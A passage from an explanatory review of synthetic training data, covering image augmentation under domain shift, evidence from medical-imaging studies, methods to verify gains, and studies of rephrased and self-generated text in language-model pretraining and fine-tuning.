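and the inner product with any other class stays at 0. This guarantee holds only if the encoder, which has never trained on the target, still gives target examples codes with these properties.

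In the image experiments, the target was the same kind of image rotated by 90 degrees, with 200 labelled examples per class. Adding an equal number of generated images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 63% to 75% on blood cells and from 41% to 53% on clothing. GANs trained only on unrotated images gave accuracies of at most 68% and 45%, and on several other datasets they did not improve accuracy.

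Anyone who knew that the target images differed from the source by a quarter turn could easily close that gap by rotating the whole labelled source dataset, but Zhu and colleagues don't include that baseline. They also don't compare their method with mixing the target images directly, so we can't tell how much the source data contributed. The rival GANs had no access to target examples, so the comparison mainly tests whether such examples help.

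### A review of 160 medical studies

Single studies tend to report a success, so it is useful to look at many together. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies of generated medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025, about three quarters of which used GANs. Adding generated images to real ones was associated with these median improvements:

| Measure | Median change |
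|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| Recall | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUC | +4.0% |
| Dice coefficient | +1.2% |

The Dice coefficient measures how well a predicted outline, such as that of a tumour, overlaps with the true one. Training on generated images alone lowered it by a median of 10.2% compared with training on real images.

The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to have a low overall risk of bias. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez also described the results instead of pooling them in a meta-analysis, because the statistics were incomplete and the studies differed greatly. Different studies report different measures, which may partly explain the contrast between classification and outlining.

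Selective publication could inflate the gains considerably. If generated images made no difference, results varied around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, and researchers published only the improvements, the median published gain would be 2.7 points. If the true gain were 2 points, the published median would be 3.6. Choices within a study can have a similar effect. If five mixing ratios are equally good and a researcher reports whichever does best on the test set, the reported result will be too high by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. The loss from training on generated images alone is harder to explain this way, because few researchers hope to find one.

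We also can't predict results in a new place from the medians. Ktena and colleagues cite an estimate that only 24% of published studies test their algorithms on outside cohorts or compare such results with those of clinicians. If the studies in the review are similar, most of the gains are for patients like those in the training set.

### How to check a gain without target data

Confirming that generated data helps in a new place or population requires labelled examples from there, and people usually generate data because they lack those examples. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. They describe a hospital that sees an improvement in its own cross-validation and passes the classifier on to another clinic, where the generated data may turn out to give no improvement or make the classifier worse.

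Testing only on data from the training source can also hide a benefit, as in the example with two means. *Weakly Conditioned Diffusion Model Augmentation for Prostate Segmentation* (2026) reports no statistically significant change in the average Dice coefficient on prostate scans from the training collection, but a substantial gain on a separate group of patients. The size of that gain is uncertain because the second group had only 32 patients, and the researchers used cross-validation on it instead of keeping it as a fully separate test set.

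Some partial checks don't need target labels. Unlabelled target images can show whether the generated ones look similar, though in the cowpea experiment a closer match didn't always mean better detection. Labelled data from somewhere other than the training and target sites can also help. Ktena and colleagues, for example, chose their lymph-node models using data from a fourth hospital before testing them on the fifth. Public collections are convenient for this, but the generator may have been trained on them. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) warns that images from general-purpose generators may resemble public benchmark data in the generators' training sets.

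A few hundred labelled target examples may be enough to confirm a gain, as Kulynych and colleagues noted, but how much they can settle depends on its size. Suppose we test two classifiers, one trained with generated data and one without, on the same *n* target examples. If the generated data correct a share *g* of the answers and spoil a share *l*, the gain is *g* − *l*, with a standard error of

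$$\sqrt{\frac{g+l-(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

If 30 of 300 examples improve and 15 get worse, the gain is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. That is reasonable evidence of a gain, though the true figure could easily be 2 points or 8. If the two classifiers disagreed just as often but the gain were only 1 point, you would need about 6,000 examples for it to reach two standard errors.

A few hundred examples are also too few to measure fairness or performance on rare diseases precisely. If 30 of the 300 patients are ill and the classifier finds 80% of them, that figure has a standard error of about 7 points. If 15 of the 30 are men and 15 are women, the standard error of the difference between the sexes is about 15 points, so only a very large gap would be detectable.

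Once we have labelled target examples, we should also consider training on them. In the example with two means, averaging 10 real draws from the new hospital gives an error of 0.10, about as good as the best generator in the table, and 100 draws give 0.01. Training a neural network takes far more examples than estimating a single mean, but ten photographs already made a large difference to the cowpea detector. The real-only baseline should therefore include any target examples available for training. Cross-validation lets each example serve for training in some runs and for testing in others. If we also use these examples to choose the generator or mixing ratio, we need to keep some out of that choice and measure the gain on them. Otherwise, the reported gain will partly reflect luck in which setting scored best.

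## Do the same rules hold for text and language models?

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. The text itself provides the labels, so a false sentence acts as a wrong label. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set. Developers use generated text in both stages, partly because the computing power available for training has grown much faster than the supply of good web text.

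### Three ways to make training text

In rephrasing, a generator rewrites a real document, for example as an encyclopaedia article. The facts come mainly from the document, while the wording and layout come from the generator. In textbook-style generation, only a topic or an outline comes from real text, and the generator supplies the facts too. In free sampling, the generator receives only a marker for the start of a text, so everything it writes comes from its own training.

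*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used the first two methods and printed some samples. One web page advertised a cooling part for a Porsche. The encyclopaedia-style version kept the advert's figures. The question-and-answer version included a question about the cooling area of the standard part, with the answer that it was 100% larger than the standard part. For a textbook, the generator turned a page about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training into a ten-chapter outline, which it then had to fill from what it had learned about baseball in training.

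Errors like the one about the Porsche can be common with small generators. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, had a one-billion-parameter model rewrite documents as questions and answers or in similar formats. Only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the document, but further training that rewarded faithfulness raised the share to 96.1%. The same judge supplied the reward and produced these figures, which inflates the second one, but a separate check of the names in each text also showed an improvement.

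### Held-out loss and task scores

Researchers judge the resulting language models in two ways. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts real text it hasn't seen:

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss falls from 3.55 to 3.41, the model gives that token about 15% more probability, as a geometric average. Task scores measure how often the model answers questions correctly, solves maths problems or writes working code.

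A language model's quiz scores and its ability to predict ordinary prose often improve together, but not always. A model trained on millions of generated questions and answers may do better on a quiz without predicting ordinary prose any better.

### One third rephrased text

Kang and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the generated text. They tested each type of generated text alone and at shares of 33% and 67%, then searched more finely for the best share. They measured loss on 15 collections of English text, such as books, court opinions and medical abstracts.

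| Generated text | Alone, compared with web text | 33% or 67% generated | Best share in the finer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia-style rephrasing | No clear gain | Little difference | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rephrasing | No clear gain | Little difference | About 50% in small runs, 30% in large ones |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse | 33% much better | Under 5% in small runs, more in large ones |

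With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained on 33% generated textbook text overtook the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens, while those trained on 67% stayed behind. Kang and colleagues see the textbook results as partly consistent with model collapse, though an ordinary difference in distribution between textbooks and the test collections would also explain them.

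The 30% figure is approximate because the finer search tested nothing between 20% and 50%. The speed-up also depends on a weak baseline. Rephrasing cleans up messy pages, and a good filter could provide some of the same benefit by discarding them.

Using a larger generator helped only up to a point. A one-billion-parameter model learned better from rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than from those by a 3-billion one. Rephrasings by a 70-billion one were no better, and its encyclopaedia-style text was consistently worse.

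### Prompt, generator or source documents?

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline and measured task scores instead of loss. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half rephrased and half original, and changed one choice at a time. The table gives the range of average scores over 12 benchmarks. A model trained only on DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection, scored 13.77.

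| What changed | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing prompt | 11.81 | 15.31 |
| Generator family, 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 14.49 | 16.55 |
| Documents to rephrase, with good web text mixed in | 12.99 | 14.77 |
| Original text mixed in, with good documents to rephrase | 12.99 | 14.32 |
| Generator size, 1 to 27 billion parameters | 14.68 | 15.31 |

The choice of prompt mattered most. The best prompt asked for a maths problem based on the document, with a worked solution. Prompts for tables, lists of common questions and tutorials also beat DCLM, but only one of eight prompts from earlier work clearly did. The worst asked the generator to restate the document's knowledge in plain passages.

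When the generator rephrased poor web pages, the choice of original text to mix in affected the score almost as much as the prompt did, moving it from 9.63 to 12.99. Above one billion parameters, generator size made little difference compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same experiment, which was 0.16 to 0.49 points. A generator with 270 million parameters was too small and scored 13.80.

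The best generator family, SmolLM2, didn't follow instructions especially well. Only 68% of its maths samples contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's. But 115 of 1,000 Qwen samples opened with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than consistent formatting. However, the models also differ in other ways, including that SmolLM2 had already been trained to rewrite text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety made the difference.

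Training on generated text alone, rather than a mix, lowered the score for tutorials from 14.30 to 12.32. It made little difference for maths problems, which scored 15.20 alone and 15.31 mixed, both higher than DCLM. The gains also varied by task. Table-style text raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, by 18.7 points, which adds about 1.6 points to the average. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that text that better matches a benchmark's format is not necessarily better training data in general.

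### Why the best share varies

When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of generated text, scores peaked between 60% and 80%, about twice the share that minimised loss for Kang and colleagues. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, offer a formula that helps to explain the difference. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, of which a share *s* are rephrased, they predict

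$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E(s).$$

The first two terms shrink with a larger model and more text. The third, which does not, can be written as

$$E(s)=E_0-u\log\big[(1-s)+\rho s\big]-v\log\big[s+\rho'(1-s)\big].$$

All the constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. The term with *u* grows when the mixture contains too little natural text, and the term with *v* when it contains too little rephrased text. ρ and ρ′ describe how well each kind of text can replace the other. In the simplest case, neither can replace the other, so ρ and ρ′ are zero and *E* is lowest at *s* = *v*/(*u* + *v*). The best share then depends only on how much of the target resembles each kind of text.

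The measured shares fit this picture. In the table, "answers" means the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Best generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on general text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on general text | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on answers to general questions | Up to 77% (extrapolated) |
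| Niklaus and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | 60% to 80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on answers to maths and coding questions | 100% |

The best share of generated text in Roberts and colleagues' experiments also grew with the computing budget, because they counted the computation used to generate the text. Rephrasing a token with their 1.7-billion-parameter generator takes about 6.8 billion operations. Training a 300-million-parameter model on that token takes 1.8 billion, so generation uses more computation than training. Training a 22-billion-parameter model on it takes 132 billion, so rephrasing adds little to the total.

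They checked the prediction by training such a 22-billion-parameter model with four shares of generated text. As predicted, 32% gave the lowest average loss over 16 collections of text, at 0.983 bits per byte compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. A third of that improvement came from one collection, which contains code in 100 programming languages. The generated text made no difference on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages.

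We would expect this if outside knowledge explains much of the gain. The natural text came from a collection of educational web pages, while the generator, SmolLM2, had also trained on large collections of code and mathematics. Roberts and colleagues likewise suggest that their models learned these subjects more easily from the generator than from the web pages. The results on retrieving photographs suggest comparing the generated text with the code and mathematics collections, added directly, but Roberts and colleagues don't include this comparison in their main experiments.

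A model can outperform the generator of its training text. With 32% rephrased text, the large model predicted 10 of the 16 collections at least slightly better than SmolLM2 did, and used about a tenth of the training computation.

### When real text is scarce

Developers with little real text and plenty of computing power usually train on the same text repeatedly, but the model overfits after several passes. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested rephrasing as an alternative in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They started with 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each one up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The model they trained had 300 million parameters.

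With real text alone and tuned repetition, the loss on held-out web text was 3.55. It fell steadily as the number of rephrasings grew, and began to level off at 3.41 with around 32 rephrasings. Kim and colleagues estimate that reaching 3.41 without rephrasing would take 1.48 times as much real text. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks improved by 5%. The researchers retuned the mixture and the number of passes over the real documents for each number of rephrasings. They expect that without this retuning, adding more generated text could crowd out the real text and raise the loss.

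They then joined all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end. This made the real text worth 1.64 times as much as in the baseline, up from 1.48. Another method split each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece led to the next. This raised the figure to 1.80, lowered the loss by a further 0.07, and brought benchmark accuracy to 9% above the baseline.

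Long documents helped partly because the model could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When Kim and colleagues used the best settings for separate rephrasings, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rephrasings. The gain was similar on the shorter half of the held-out documents, so it wasn't limited to long texts.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so outside knowledge could explain these gains. This is especially likely for the inserted passages, which were generated with a prompt for "any missing background knowledge". Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think outside knowledge is not the full explanation. One is that a learner five times larger gained even more from the same generated text, but this is weak evidence because a larger learner may simply absorb more of the generator's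 outside knowledge.

A better argument comes from averaging the predictions of several models (an ensemble), which removes errors due to chance in training. Training on text sampled from an earlier model with the same architecture and training data improved a single model but did not change the loss that a very large ensemble would reach. Such text therefore seems to reduce the same errors as averaging. Rephrased text lowered that loss by at least 0.12, so it must also do something else.

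The most direct test of outside knowledge is a second experiment by Roberts and colleagues. Each generator was the same size as the learner and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens. To teach it to rephrase, they fine-tuned it on a stronger model's rephrased versions of 1,000 of the documents, about 7 million tokens. Training on the best mixture of real and rephrased text gave a lower loss than the best run on real text alone at every model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

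Seven million tokens is 0.14% of the original text, too little to contain much general knowledge. Closed-set augmentation can therefore help with text, as it does with images, though people still supplied useful knowledge through the prompts, as they do when they decide to flip a photograph. For the largest learner, the best share of generated text rose from 13% when the computing budget allowed three passes over the real text to 71% when it allowed 24. On general questions, training on real text alone still worked better at the two smallest budgets.

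When text is scarce, rephrasing it helps more if the new versions are faithful to the original. Yu and Xiong trained a 400-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion real tokens and measured its average accuracy on nine tasks. Repeating the real text gave 46.8%, and adding rephrased and reformatted versions gave 50.3%. Using versions from a generator trained without a reward for faithfulness gave 48.5%. Training on as many tokens of fresh real text gave 51.2%.

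For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Yu and Xiong's method beat fresh real text by an average score of 55.8% to 55.6%. The model scored five points higher on a test of common-sense questions but three points lower on HellaSwag. Yu and Xiong also rewarded the generator for text that resembled what a model learns from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so the generator had outside guidance about what tests look like. Their results support rephrasing text over repeating it, but they don't show that rephrasing can replace new text for every purpose.

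### Learning from its own unprompted text

Free sampling lacks even this guidance, because the model is given no document, topic or question. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled about 5 million tokens from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned the same model on them. They trained for 40 passes at a very low learning rate, and removed samples that overlapped with the test questions.

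The model improved on tests of reasoning, maths and coding. Its gains on two multiple-choice tests grew over 20 to 30 passes and then lasted. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most random samples produced a sharp early gain that later faded. The same amount of text from Common Corpus, a public collection in many languages, didn't improve maths and made coding worse. Common Corpus is a weak control here because its mix of languages may suit these mostly English tests poorly.

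A model's own samples can't contain any information that its weights lack. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore propose that the training brings out abilities the model already had but didn't fully use. To see whether other text would work as well, they trained the same small Qwen model on samples from three other models:

| Model that wrote the text | Relation to the learner | Effect |
|---|---|---|
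| Qwen2.5-0.5B | The learner itself | Largest gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Larger, same generation | Smaller gains |
| Qwen3-8B | Larger and more capable, trained differently | Smaller still |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Different family | Little gain, often a loss |

The order was clearest for reasoning and coding. The more capable of the two large Qwen models was the less useful source, so ability alone isn't enough. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of generated text depends on how compatible its source is with the model being trained.

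When the experiment was repeated with LLaMA-3.2-1B as the learner, training on its own text did not improve maths and made coding much worse. Scores on multiple-choice tests rose a little, but Common Corpus often did as well or better. Text from the small Qwen model was no better for LLaMA than LLaMA's own, and was worse on two tests. This is evidence against Qwen's text being better for every model. But LLaMA gained so little from any text that the experiment could hardly have shown a strong advantage for one source over another.

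The improvement can't be explained by some samples happening to resemble the test questions. Alemohammad and colleagues divided Qwen's samples by their similarity to GSM8K problems and trained a separate model on each part, and the two models improved by almost the same amount. How likely the learner already finds the text doesn't explain the improvement either. Under the small Qwen model, its own most random samples had an average loss of 9.10 per token and LLaMA's had 9.01, but only one of the two sets helped.

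Those averages also show that much of the text can't have been ordinary prose, because a loss of 9, in natural logarithms, means the learner gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. It is hard to see what the model could learn from the text's content.

Alemohammad and colleagues hypothesise that text from a compatible source changes the learner's weights in a direction that suits what it has already learned, but they didn't measure those directions. They also tested few model families, so the ranking may not hold for others.

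In a further experiment, they measured how much training text two Pythia models could reproduce word for word. After training on its own samples, the larger model reproduced about 34 passages of ordinary text, down from 540, and about half as much code. It also assigned lower probability to the true continuations of its old training passages. Yet its scores on two reasoning tests rose by roughly 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the gains are unlikely to have come from reinforcing memorised text. Fine-tuning on other text might also have erased the passages, but the experiment did not test this.

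Other fine-tuning studies also found that the strongest model isn't always the best generator. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) got good results by choosing a different generator for each prompt, based partly on what the learner can absorb. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), choosing a generator from the learner's own family substantially improved multilingual fine-tuning. But *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions lowered its coding scores. Solutions written entirely by a stronger model lowered the score on one coding benchmark by 10%, while solutions that the two models wrote together raised it, even though the stronger model wrote more than three quarters of the tokens.

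Compatibility may matter less in pretraining. A new model starts with random weights, so it has no learned behaviour for the text to disrupt. That would explain why Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from text generated by SmolLM2, even though the model they trained used a Qwen design.

### What carries over from images

Surface similarity is a poor guide for text too. Kang and colleagues compared how often individual tokens appeared in the training and test collections. Common Crawl matched the test collections most closely, yet mixtures with rephrased text gave a lower loss. Similarity to the task matters more, since question-and-answer formats helped most on questions. Likewise, practice material for a visual benchmark helped most on that benchmark. None of these text studies tried covariance matching, which selects images by their spread. SmolLM2's varied samples fit the finding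 that variety matters once the examples are good enough, and Qwen 3's repeated openings resemble the uniform pictures from newer image generators.

The amount of generated data has similar effects in text and images. Too much can hurt, the best share of generated data rises when real data are scarce, and extra samples from the same source bring diminishing gains. But we can't apply a ratio from an image experiment to text, because even for the same language model the best share ranged from about a third to all of the data, depending on the test.

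Outside knowledge also helps in both fields, most clearly when the real data contain little information about the target, but it isn't always necessary. Rephrasing most resembles the image methods that start from a real photograph, while textbook-style generation is more like drawing a picture from a caption. In both fields, staying close to a real example was usually safer. Kim and colleagues compare rephrasing to simple changes such as blurring a photograph, but blurring needs only a simple rule, while rephrasing needs a model that can change the wording without changing the meaning.

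Training on generated data alone works better for text than for images. Image classifiers trained only on generated pictures usually did much worse than those trained on photographs. Language models trained only on rephrased text roughly matched those trained on unfiltered web text, and models trained only on generated maths problems scored higher on benchmarks than those trained on a filtered collection. However, rephrased text keeps most of the original content, so it is less fully generated than a picture made from a prompt.

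The dependence on the learner's model family has no close match in the image experiments. The same images could help one network and hurt another, but the difference mostly tracked how much room each network had to improve. Images chosen to suit a ResNet-50 also worked well for other networks. No image study described here compared training a pretrained network on samples from itself, from a closely related model and from an unrelated one, so we don't know whether the same ranking would appear.
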